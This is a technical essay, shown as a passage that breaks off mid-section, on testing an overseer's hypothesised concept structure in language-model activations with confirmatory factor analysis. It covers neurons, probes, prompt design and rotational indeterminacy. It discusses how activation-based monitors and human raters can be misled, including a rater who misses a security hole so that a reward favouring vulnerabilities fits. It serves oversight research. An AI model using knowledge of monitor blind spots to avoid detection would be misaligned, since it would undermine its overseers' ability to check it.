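# Confirmatory factor analysis as a test of hypothesised concept structure in model activations

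## The question, the factor model and a small example

Confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) is a statistical method for testing a claim about why measurements vary together. The analyst takes many measurements of the same cases, specifies how a few unobserved quantities affect them, and checks whether the observed correlations fit. Psychologists use it mostly on questionnaires. Feraco and Toffalini (2025) give a simple example in *SEMbeddings*. Anxious people tend to agree with "I feel anxious at the moment" and "My hands are sweating", but anxiety does not affect their answer to "I like chocolate". If anxiety is the common cause, the first two answers should correlate across people, and neither should correlate with the third.

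A language model also yields measurements that vary together. It computes many intermediate numbers while it processes a text, and anyone with access to the model can record them. An overseer, meaning the person or system that supervises an AI system and interprets its internal states, might, for example, expect some neurons to respond to false claims, others to respond to harmful requests, and the two concepts to tend to go together. This hypothesis is a concept model, which lists concepts, the measured variables that each should affect, and the relations that the overseer expects between the concepts. It has the same form as the psychologist's claim about anxiety, so CFA might be able to test it before anyone builds a monitor on it.

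Such a test would be useful because a concept model can be wrong in ways that are not obvious. For example, an overseer's list of concepts might have a single entry for untrue statements. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model from Google, represents falsehood and impossibility as different directions. A monitor based on the single entry would mix these two signals, and could flag a fairy tale while missing a plausible lie.

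A concept can also be real but have the wrong name. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) trained two simple classifiers on activations from two larger Gemma models, taken just after the model had answered a question. One predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other predicted whether the model would commit to the answer or abstain. Reported confidence followed commitment more closely than correctness, so an overseer who takes high confidence to mean "probably right" is mistaking commitment for correctness.

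### What there is to measure

An activation is a number that a network computes while it processes an input. A neuron is one of the network's computing units, and it has one activation for each token (a word or piece of a word). The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token. Each layer of a language model receives this list, adds to its values and passes it on. In Gemma 3 4B, the list has 2,560 entries.

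Researchers disagree about which of these objects corresponds to a concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several meanings of "feature", including a single neuron, a direction in activation space and a component of a circuit. Single neurons were the early candidates, but some respond to several unrelated concepts.

A direction is a weighted combination of many activations, and researchers usually find one by subtraction. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, built one for each of six occupational roles, including a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law. They recorded a model's activations when it answered a question in the role, subtracted its activations when it answered the same question with no role assigned, and averaged the differences over many questions. Projecting a new input's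 activations onto a direction means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products, which gives one number per input.

Researchers can use CFA without settling the dispute first, because any number the network produces once per input can serve as a measured variable. Inputs take the place of the people who fill in a questionnaire, and neurons or projections take the place of its items.

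The overseer has to specify how the concepts relate, because concepts often vary together. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports a strong pattern of correlations among projections of language models' word vectors onto 28 axes of meaning, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. A concept model that treated all its concepts as independent would have failed on these data.

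### An overseer's ontology in formal terms

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the overseer's concepts a mathematical form. They study the ratings people use to train AI systems, which mislead when the rater is mistaken about what the system did. In an early example they cite, raters watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved the wrong behaviour because they believed the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it.

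Their human belief model has a finite set of features, which are the high-level properties that matter to the rater. The ontology is a function that maps every possible behaviour b to a list s(b), with one number per feature for how strongly the behaviour really has it. A belief function maps every observation o to a list t(o) of the strengths that the rater believes are present. If the list w holds the value that the rater places on each feature, the true worth of a behaviour is the weighted sum w·s(b), and the rating is w·t(o). The model also restricts which lists w are possible.

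When s and t differ, the ratings can fail to show what the rater values. Suppose that the features of a piece of code are vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity, in that order. One program is valid and has a security hole, so its true strengths are (1, 0, 0, 1). The rater misses the hole and believes (0, 0, 0, 1). If the rater sees no hole in the other programs either, every believed list begins with a zero, so the first weight affects none of the ratings, and we cannot tell from them whether the rater dislikes security holes or likes them. A reward that favours vulnerabilities fits the ratings exactly. Lang and Forré also show that adding one program whose hole the rater does notice removes the ambiguity, even though the rater still misjudges the first program, but this works only for someone who knows the belief function.

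For each behaviour b, a network has an internal list n(b) with one number per neuron. A linear ontology translation is a matrix T that satisfies T n(b) = s(b) for every behaviour, so each of the overseer's features is a fixed weighted sum of activations. The translation is belief-compatible if it also turns the network's internal list for each observation into t(o). Lang and Forré cite sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large dictionary, as a reason to think such translations exist. They assume that an exact translation exists for a sufficiently capable network.

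That assumption is close to what an overseer would like to check. CFA works in the opposite direction, with a model that goes from concepts to activations. It also needs a claim about which activations should vary together, which Lang and Forré's ontology does not contain. This extra claim makes it possible to refute the concept model.

### The factor model

In the notation of Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, the model is

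x = Λξ + ε

Here x is the list of measured variables for one input, say the activations of eight neurons. The list ξ (xi) holds the factors. A factor is an unobserved variable that makes several measured variables vary together, and in this application each factor stands for one hypothesised concept. Λ (capital lambda) is a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each factor. Its entries are the loadings: a loading is the amount by which a neuron's activation changes when the factor rises by one unit and the other factors stay put. The list ε (epsilon) holds the part of each activation that the factors do not account for. For the first neuron, with two factors, the equation reads

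x₁ = λ₁₁ξ₁ + λ₁₂ξ₂ + ε₁

Nobody observes ξ, so nobody can check this equation input by input. The check goes through the covariances. Put every measured variable on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, so that covariances are correlations, and give each factor mean 0 and variance 1 too. Let Φ (phi) be the table of correlations between the factors, and Ψ (psi) the table of covariances between the entries of ε. Assume that ε is independent of the factors. Multiplying x by its own transpose and averaging over inputs produces four terms. The two that pair a factor with an entry of ε average to zero, which leaves

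Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Λᵀ is Λ with rows and columns swapped and Σ (sigma) is the table of correlations that the concept model implies. In the ordinary case Ψ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. These are the unique variances, the part of each neuron's variance that the shared factors leave unexplained. All the correlations between different neurons must then come out of ΛΦΛᵀ. Two neurons may correlate because they load on the same factor, or because they load on factors that are themselves correlated, and for no other reason.

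Peeters points out that the factor model, which originated in psychology, can also be viewed as a linear autoencoder or as a generative neural network with a single hidden layer.

### Exploring and confirming

Exploratory factor analysis (EFA) and CFA both use this equation, and Peeters treats them as the same model under different restrictions. In EFA the analyst chooses the number of factors and lets every measured variable load on every factor. In CFA the analyst also decides beforehand which loadings are zero. An exploratory solution describes the data, and the analyst names the factors afterwards. Its loadings are not unique, since one can rotate the factors and loadings together without changing Σ. In a confirmatory model the analyst names the factors in advance, and the model can fail to fit the data.

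Finding the expected number of factors is only weak evidence for a hypothesised structure. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) had five language models answer a questionnaire about self-regulated learning, based on a theory with five dimensions. An exploratory analysis of the answers from Claude, Anthropic's model, also gave five factors, but one of them generally combined three of the theoretical dimensions. Counting the factors would miss this discrepancy, whereas a confirmatory model whose loadings specify the five dimensions tests for it.

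A confirmatory analysis can follow an exploratory one, provided the two use different data. In *Deep Semantics Analysis for Scale Development*, Milano, Pizzo and colleagues (2026) ran an exploratory analysis on a language model's encodings of the meanings of 58 questionnaire items and obtained six factors. They then fitted the resulting structure as a confirmatory model to the answers of 367 students. An overseer could do something similar with two separate sets of prompts.

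Exploratory factor analysis came before confirmatory factor analysis. Charles Spearman started the field in 1904, when he inferred a single factor of general intelligence from the correlations among measures of scholastic ability. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the method's purpose as separating the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test. Louis Thurstone extended the approach to several factors in the 1930s. The Swedish statistician Karl Jöreskog contributed most to the confirmatory version. In 1969 he published a practical way to estimate a model with some loadings fixed beforehand and to test it against the data.

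### Eight neurons and two concepts

A small invented example shows what a concept model predicts. An overseer of a chatbot works with two concepts, "the claim is false" and "the request is harmful". The overseer expects neurons 1 to 4 to respond to the first and neurons 5 to 8 to the second. Harmful requests and false claims turn up together more often than chance would have it, so the two factors have a correlation of 0.3. The remaining values are these:

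| Neurons | Loading on "the claim is false" | Loading on "the request is harmful" | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.51 |

Each neuron has variance 1 and a loading of 0.7, so its factor contributes 0.7² = 0.49 and its unique variance is 0.51. About half of the variation in each neuron is therefore unrelated to either concept, which makes this a fairly undemanding model of what neurons do.

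Now take neurons 1 and 2. Both load on the falsehood factor, whose variance is 1, so the implied correlation is

0.7 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.49

Neurons 1 and 5 load on different factors, and the only connection between them is the correlation of the factors:

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.147

Eight neurons form 28 pairs. The two neurons in a pair should correlate at 0.49 if they belong to the same concept (12 pairs) and at 0.147 if they belong to different concepts (16 pairs).

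Neuron 1 has a zero loading on harmfulness in the table, but it still correlates with the harmfulness factor at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, because false claims and harmful requests tend to occur together. The zero means that harmfulness makes no difference to neuron 1 among inputs with the same value of the falsehood factor. An overseer who checked only whether neuron 1 is more active on harmful requests would find that it is, and could wrongly classify it as a harmfulness neuron.

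In a real analysis, the overseer would not know the values 0.7 and 0.3. The concept model would fix eight loadings at zero, and the software would estimate the other eight loadings and the factor correlation from the data. These nine estimates would have to account for 28 correlations, so the model could fail to fit in many ways.

Suppose a second overseer believes that a single concept, "something is wrong with this text", affects all eight neurons. With one factor, the correlation between any two neurons is the product of their loadings, so r₁₂ × r₅₆ must equal r₁₅ × r₂₆, since both products contain the same four loadings. In the example, the first product is 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.240 and the second is 0.147 × 0.147 = 0.022. No choice of loadings can make these products equal, so the correlations alone rule out the second overseer's model. The difference between the products depends on the factor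 correlation, which is 0.3 here. If it were 1, every pair would correlate at 0.49 and the data could not distinguish the two overseers' models.

### Existing work closest to the test

Nobody appears to have run this test on a language model. As of early December 2026, searches turn up no published study that fits a confirmatory factor model to neurons or residual-stream activations, so how well it would work can only be inferred from the mathematics and from related studies.

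Several of these apply CFA to the behaviour of language models rather than to their internals. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares six rival factor structures for benchmark questions, treating each language model as a respondent. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues had earlier fitted an exploratory three-factor model to the scores of 29 language models, and Ilić and Gignac then fitted a confirmatory model to a much larger collection. Such results describe which abilities go together across language models, but not how any single one represents a concept. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) uses questionnaire answers from people and language models. The expected factor structure did not hold in every group, so the researchers could not make the formal comparison between groups that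 they would have preferred.

Feraco and Toffalini come closer, because they fit CFA to numbers from inside a language model. They used a model to convert each item of a 96-item questionnaire, with four items for each of 24 character strengths, into an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the meaning of a sentence. They then computed the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings (1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles) and treated the table of similarities as a correlation matrix.

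One of their experiments resembles the dispute between the two overseers. For each of the 276 possible pairs of strengths, they fitted a model that wrongly merged the two into one factor. Their four measures of fit detected the error in almost every case, though one of them, taken alone, missed it in 5% of the models. Only 11 of the 24 models with a single strength fitted, although these models should have been correct. Some of those rejections look like false alarms. Yanitski and Westbury (2026) report in *semanticfa* that when Feraco and Toffalini fitted the same kinds of models to the answers of 31,697 people, about half of the models rejected on the embeddings fitted the answers.

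Feraco and Toffalini wanted to test the questionnaire, so their study should not be read as a trial run for activations. Their data table is also transposed relative to the overseer's. Their variables are sentences, and the similarity of two sentences is a sum over the coordinates of the embedding, whereas the overseer treats the coordinates as variables and correlates them across inputs. The study still provides evidence that a confirmatory model can detect a merged concept, and a reason to distrust such a model's rejections.

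Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, test a hypothesised structure against activations, but without factors. The hypothesised structure is the table of correlations between 16 psychological traits in 272 Taiwanese students. They found a direction in the residual stream for each trait, computed the cosine similarity of every pair of directions, and compared these 120 values with the human correlations. In the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the two sets correlated at 0.66. In the seven models without instruction tuning, the correlation was at most 0.14.

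Hsu and colleagues got a different result with a second method. They trained linear predictors to estimate the students' answers from the activations, then correlated the predictions with one another. The agreement with the human table was 0.82 for the Qwen model without instruction training and 0.84 for the instruction-trained version. Some of that agreement may come from training the predictors, since their targets were human answers. Either way, the result of testing the same hypothesis on the same network depended heavily on how the researchers turned concepts into measured variables, and CFA would have the same problem.

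The closest work in terms of data is *From Directions to Regions*, in which Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted factor models to the residual streams of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used 100 million activations for each fit, so factor analysis is feasible at this scale. Their analysis is exploratory, with no loadings set to zero in advance. Unlike the equation above, their model divides the activation space into between 1,000 and 32,000 regions, each with its own mean and ten factors, because they think activations form clusters and vary differently within each. A broad concept such as emotion typically spread over several neighbouring regions. If activations do cluster this way, a single Λ for all text averages over regions in which the same neurons covary differently, and whether a concept model fits will depend on the mixture of prompts the overseer uses.

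## Choosing the prompts and the measured variables

A factor analysis takes a table with one row per prompt and one column per measured variable. The fit depends only on how the columns vary together, so it depends on which variables the overseer records and on which prompts. Changing either can make a concept model that fit before fail, even though the network is the same.

### Candidates for the measured variables

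Neurons are the obvious candidates for the measured variables. In current research, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, a part of each layer that processes every token separately. With neurons as the variables, a good fit would mean that the neurons assigned to a concept become more and less active together, and that the listed concepts explain all the correlations between neurons.

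The coordinates of the residual stream are just as easy to record, but they are harder to interpret. Layers read from and write to the stream through weight matrices, so one could rotate its coordinates, adjust the matrices to match, and get a network with essentially the same outputs. There is therefore little reason to expect an individual coordinate to have a specific meaning. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives another reason to treat residual-stream coordinates differently from neurons. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Linsefors expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, almost any concept will load on many residual-stream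 coordinates, and a concept model that fixes most loadings at zero will fail there.

Each latent of a sparse autoencoder is an entry in its learned dictionary, meant to capture a single feature. A concept model that uses latents as its measured variables predicts which of them activate together, so testing the model also partly tests the autoencoder. Such a model works poorly for concepts whose parts occur in place of one another. Suppose one latent responds to false claims about geography and another to false claims about medicine, each on 1% of tokens and never on the same token. Their correlation is about −0.01. Both latents respond to falsehoods, but a falsehood factor on which both load positively requires a positive correlation. Factor analysis identifies concepts from parts that occur together, so narrow neurons would cause the same problem. Averaging over whole texts helps only if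 the same texts tend to contain both kinds of false claim.

The overseer can also transpose the table, so that prompts become the variables and neurons the cases, much as Feraco and Toffalini did with questionnaire items. The overseer then tests whether the prompts fall into the expected groups, based on the activation patterns they produce. One advantage is that rotating the coordinates does not change the cosine similarity of two activation patterns. But some neurons are highly active on almost any text, which makes all prompts look alike unless the overseer first subtracts each neuron's average. Significance tests also lose their usual meaning, because the neurons of a network are not a random sample from a larger population. A good fit would describe how these particular prompts group, but would not show which neurons carry which concept.

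### Probes trained on the concepts under test

A probe is a simple classifier or a direction that researchers fit to labelled examples so that its output tracks a concept. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight language models. They found each direction by subtracting the activations under two system prompts with opposite instructions, such as to be sad or to be happy, and scaling the difference by the variance. If the overseer trained the probes on the concepts under test, that training fixes part of the confirmatory factor analysis result in advance, even though probe outputs look ideal for the analysis because each column is already named for a concept.

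Suppose an overseer trains four falsehood probes on the same labels. Each probe's output correlates with the label at 0.9, and the probes make independent errors. Any two outputs then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a single factor, the label itself, fits the correlations perfectly. The overseer has learned only that the label is predictable from the activations, which was already clear when the training succeeded.

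A good fit does not show that the network learned the concept. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and sparse autoencoders can both produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. A random network's activations still carry a good deal of information about the input words, which a probe can use. Repeating the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control. If the concept model also fits the untrained copy, its fit on the trained network is not evidence of anything the network learned.

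Correlations between the labels used to train the probes can also produce correlations between the factors. If most of the false claims in the training examples were also harmful, the falsehood probe will partly detect harm, and the falsehood and harmfulness factors will correlate even on prompts where falsehood and harm are uncorrelated.

A milder version of the problem arises with neurons, when the overseer picks those that respond most strongly to a concept and then tests them on the same prompts. With 100,000 neurons that produce pure noise and 100 prompts, the best few will correlate with any label at about 0.4 by chance, and hence with one another at about 0.16, which is enough to suggest a weak factor. Méloux and colleagues recall that neuroscientists who selected and tested on the same data found spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

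Fresh prompts remove the chance correlations, since neurons that correlated only through noise will not do so again. Probes trained on the same label will still correlate because they share that label. Training each probe on different material would help more, with one trained on false claims about geography, another on arithmetic errors, and a third on invented quotations. That training would not force the three outputs to correlate on new prompts, so a common falsehood factor would be informative.

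Another option is to choose neurons without labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by the passages that activate them most, by automated descriptions and by what they contribute to the output. Neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This lower accuracy is acceptable for factor analysis, because the model can account for a less accurate detector with a lower loading and a larger unique variance.

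### The fit depends on the coordinate system

The factor model assumes that Ψ is diagonal, meaning that the unique parts of the variables do not covary. Tipping and Bishop call this the model's key assumption in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*. But whether Ψ is diagonal depends on the choice of axes.

Take two measured variables, x₁ and x₂, whose unique parts are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 3. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which gives two new variables:

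u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

The rotation loses no information, since one can compute x₁ and x₂ from u and v. The unique parts of u and v each have variance (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and their covariance is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, or −1 if the rotation goes the other way. Ψ is therefore no longer diagonal, although the data are the same.

The choice of axes alone can make a concept model fail. If we add two more variables, x₃ and x₄, and let all four load at 1 on a single factor with variance 1, every pair has covariance 1 and a one-factor model fits exactly. When we replace x₁ and x₂ with u and v, the factor cancels out of v because it affects x₁ and x₂ equally, so v has covariance 0 with x₃ and x₄. The loading of v must therefore be 0, which in a one-factor model implies that u and v do not covary. The model fails because their actual covariance is 1. An overseer who saw only the rotated data might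 conclude that a second concept connects u and v, when their covariance comes only from the choice of axes.

The zero loadings are just as fragile. In the example of the eight neurons, neuron 1 had loadings of 0.7 on falsehood and 0 on harmfulness, and neuron 5 had the reverse. Rotating those two by 45 degrees gives two variables that each load on both concepts, at 0.49 in size. (This rotates the measured variables, not the factors as in exploratory analysis.)

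Changing the units does not cause this problem. Peeters notes that multiplying each variable by its own constant multiplies its estimated loadings by that constant and its unique variance by the constant's square, so it doesn't matter if one neuron's activations are a hundred times larger than its neighbour's. Tipping and Bishop contrast this with probabilistic principal component analysis, a related model that gives every variable the same unique variance. That model keeps its form when the axes are rotated, but not when each variable is rescaled separately. In the example, the rotation would have left Ψ unchanged if both unique variances had been 2.

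Shafran and colleagues fitted their factor models with a diagonal Ψ in residual-stream coordinates. They treat the space that the factors span as meaningful and do not rely on any single loading. An overseer who tests whether particular loadings are zero does rely on single loadings, and so needs measured variables that are each interpretable.

### Are neurons a meaningful basis?

A structural reason to prefer neurons is that the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. This means one cannot rotate the neurons and compensate by adjusting other weights, as one can in the residual stream. The neuron axes are therefore special to the network's computation, though an overseer may still be unable to interpret them.

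For years most researchers thought individual neurons were not good units to measure. The usual reason is that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). The standard example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that this view rests largely on a misreading of early evidence. Cammarata inspected what activates individual neurons, treating the positive and negative sides of each (its two "poles") separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.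 Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to growth during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. One neuron's strong activations concern the Titanic, while its weak ones also concern other voyages and steam engines. This matters for factor analysis because covariances are calculated from weak activations as well as strong ones.

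A single loading implies that if more of a concept raises a neuron's activation, less of it lowers the activation. If the neuron's negative activations have a different role from its positive ones, the table should have two columns for that neuron, one for the size of its positive activations and one for the size of its negative ones. The model has to allow for a negative correlation between these columns, because one is zero whenever the other is not. For a normally distributed activation centred on zero, the correlation is about −0.47.

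In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations in each forward pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. A neuron had most of its effect when its activation was above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. An overseer could set activations between those percentiles to zero before computing correlations. The test would then focus on the activations that have the most effect, but the data columns would consist mostly of zeros.

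Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied neurons' outputs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. They interpreted these vectors and tested the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

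That figure is less reassuring for an overseer than it seems, because factor analysis uses the activations, which show when a neuron fires but not what it contributes. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both to answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to answers about who wrote one of the Gospels. Its output is a single concept, but its activation would load on both hacking and scripture, so a concept model that assigned it to hacking alone would be wrong.

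They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This isn't a problem for the overseer, because a factor needs several measured variables anyway. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide separate support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

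The case against comes partly from scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An overseer of a larger model therefore has many more active neurons to account for on every token.

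The same study found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the tokens by an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises the related worry that the results may depend on the texts. The author would like to see them repeated on gibberish, jailbreaks and prompts with new patterns that a model must learn on the spot. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

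On balance, the 2026 findings make neurons the best default for a concept model, ahead of residual-stream coordinates, but they do not show that Ψ is diagonal in the neuron basis. A neuron can have one clear function and still share variation with its neighbours that no listed concept explains. An overseer could check this with an exploratory analysis, fitting the same number of factors to the neurons and to randomly rotated copies of them. If Ψ is diagonal specifically in the neuron basis, the unrotated version should fit clearly better.

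### What the prompts leave out and tie together

Confirmatory factor analysis cannot detect a concept that does not vary across the prompts. If no prompt in the set is harmful, the harmfulness factor has no variance, so it produces no correlation among the neurons that respond to harm. An overseer might then remove harmfulness from the concept model even though the network represents it.

Rare concepts also produce little correlation between neurons. Suppose that two neurons correlate at 0.49 when a concept is present in half the prompts and absent from the rest. The variance of the concept is p(1 − p), where p is the share of prompts that contain it, so the variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.01 when the share falls from one half to one in a hundred. If the unique variances stay the same, the correlation between the two neurons falls to 0.04. A random sample of ordinary text will contain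 few examples of most concepts that interest an overseer, which is a good reason to write prompts for the purpose.

The prompts also determine how the factors correlate with each other. The table shows three sets of 1,000 prompts, where falsehood and harmfulness are yes-or-no properties of each prompt and the loadings stay at 0.7.

| Prompt set | False and harmful | False only | Harmful only | Neither | Factor correlation | Correlation of neurons 1 and 5 |
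|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly paired | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Always paired | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 1 | 0.49 |

The network is identical in all three rows. In the middle row, an overseer could easily mistake a habit of the prompt writer for a connection inside the network. The last row is the case described earlier, where the factor correlation is 1 and the data cannot separate the two concepts.

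A balanced set avoids this. It also makes the correlation between the factors worth interpreting. If falsehood and harmfulness are independent in the prompts but the two factors still correlate, the cause is either in the network or in another property of the prompts that the overseer failed to balance, most likely length, topic or wording. For example, if all the false claims come from one template, the falsehood factor may reflect only that template.

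Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, used a design that controls some of these. They had a language model complete 304 open-ended text beginnings in two ways for each of 50 concepts, once expressing the concept and once neutrally. Both versions share the same beginnings, so the way the texts open cannot explain a difference in activations. The design varies one concept at a time, which suits finding a direction for each. To test a concept model, the overseer would also have to cross the concepts, for example by writing false claims into both harmful and harmless requests.

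Ten yes-or-no concepts give 1,024 combinations, but the overseer does not need them all. Standard experimental designs can balance every pair among up to eleven concepts with 12 combinations. The harder problem is that some combinations make no sense, or read so oddly that the network may respond to the oddness.

Balanced prompts do not resemble the texts that a deployed system receives, so a factor model that fits them may not fit in use. In ordinary text, however, much of the covariance between neurons can reflect which word the network is processing. Shafran and colleagues, who sampled activations from a large public collection of text, found regions of activation space that contained little besides one word, such as "in". It seems best to use balanced prompts to separate the concepts, and then to check on a sample of real traffic whether the loadings stay roughly the same.

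### Layer and token position

Each prompt yields activations at every layer and token, and the overseer has to decide which ones go into that prompt's row. Martorell and Bianchi show how much the position can matter. They read their probes at the start of the assistant's next message, after either the user's real next message or a question asking the model to rate its own state. The self-rating question moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous answer moved them just as far.

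The ordering of the conversations also changed. Probe scores at the starts of two consecutive assistant messages correlated at a median of 0.50. When the rating question came before the second reading, that reading correlated at only 0.12 with the score after the real next message. An overseer who adds "Is this claim true?" to every prompt will therefore probably measure a different state from the one present in ordinary use. All columns should come from corresponding positions, such as the last token of the user's request, or from an average over the whole reply.

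There is no agreed rule for choosing the layer. Shafran and colleagues used layers about one third and two thirds of the way through each network, and Shafran and Geva used five depths between 20% and 95%. Martorell and Bianchi chose, for each concept, the layer at which the probe best separated 40 held-out texts. An overseer who selects a layer this way should use different texts in the factor analysis, for the reason given above for neurons.

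Combining layers in one factor model is also difficult because each layer adds to the residual stream it receives, so the same coordinate in neighbouring layers is correlated whatever the concepts are. Neurons in an early layer can also directly drive neurons in a later one. The basic factor model does not include these effects, so they will appear as misfit. Using a single layer is simpler, but it will miss any concept the network computes elsewhere.

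### Tokens of one text are not separate cases

Recording every token in a thousand 500-token texts gives 500,000 rows of data with little effort. But the usual tests assume that the rows are independent, and tokens from one text share a topic, a style and much of their context.

Survey statisticians have a rule for how much such clustering increases the variance of an average. If each cluster contains m cases, and two cases from the same cluster correlate at ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. The rule also applies to a covariance, which is an average of products, with ρ as the correlation between products from the same cluster. For m = 500 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the factor is 50.9. The 500,000 rows then carry about as much information as 9,800 independent ones, and standard errors that ignore the clustering are too small by a factor of about seven.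 In a significance test that uses those standard errors, ordinary sampling noise would look like evidence against the concept model.

The simplest remedy is to use one row per text, taken from a fixed token position or averaged over the tokens. This suits concepts that belong to a text as a whole, such as whether it is a harmful request. For concepts that change from word to word, the overseer can keep the tokens and fit a multilevel model, which education researchers use for pupils within classes. The model splits the covariances into two tables, one for differences between text averages and one for differences between tokens within a text, and each table can have its own factors. For example, two neurons that are active in the same texts but never on the same tokens would correlate in the first table but not in the second.

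Texts can depend on one another too. Martorell and Bianchi used the same 100 conversation topics for all eight models. Their statistical models included separate terms for each conversation and each topic, and they computed the uncertainty of several other statistics by resampling whole topics. An overseer can likewise resample whole families of prompts, where a family includes every prompt built from the same template or opening. Families should also stay together when the overseer divides the prompts into one set for choosing neurons and another for the test, because the test set is not really new if it contains variants of templates used to choose the neurons.

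## Turning the concept model into restrictions that fix the factors

Once the table of activations exists, the overseer has to express the concept model as restrictions on the equation Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ. Most of these restrictions are zeros in Λ, and each zero is a claim that a concept does not directly affect a neuron. Some zeros only determine which factors the analysis is about. The rest are predictions that can be false. An overseer who confuses the two may think a model passed a test when it could not have failed.

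### Rotational indeterminacy

Let m be the number of factors and T any invertible m × m matrix. Replace Λ by ΛT, and Φ by T⁻¹Φ(T⁻¹)ᵀ. The implied correlations are then

(ΛT)[T⁻¹Φ(T⁻¹)ᵀ](ΛT)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

because each T cancels against its inverse. The new factors are T⁻¹ξ, so each is a weighted sum of the old ones. Psychometricians call this a rotation, although T may also stretch and skew. It acts on the factors and leaves the measured variables alone, unlike the rotation of neurons discussed earlier. The fit depends on the factors only through Σ, so no amount of data can favour one rotation over another.

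In the example of the eight neurons, the falsehood factor ξ₁ and the harmfulness factor ξ₂ correlate at 0.3. Take their sum and their difference, each rescaled to variance 1:

η₁ = (ξ₁ + ξ₂)/√2.6 and η₂ = (ξ₁ − ξ₂)/√1.4

| | Loading on ξ₁ | Loading on ξ₂ | Loading on η₁ | Loading on η₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1–4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.564 | 0.414 |
| Neurons 5–8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.564 | −0.414 |

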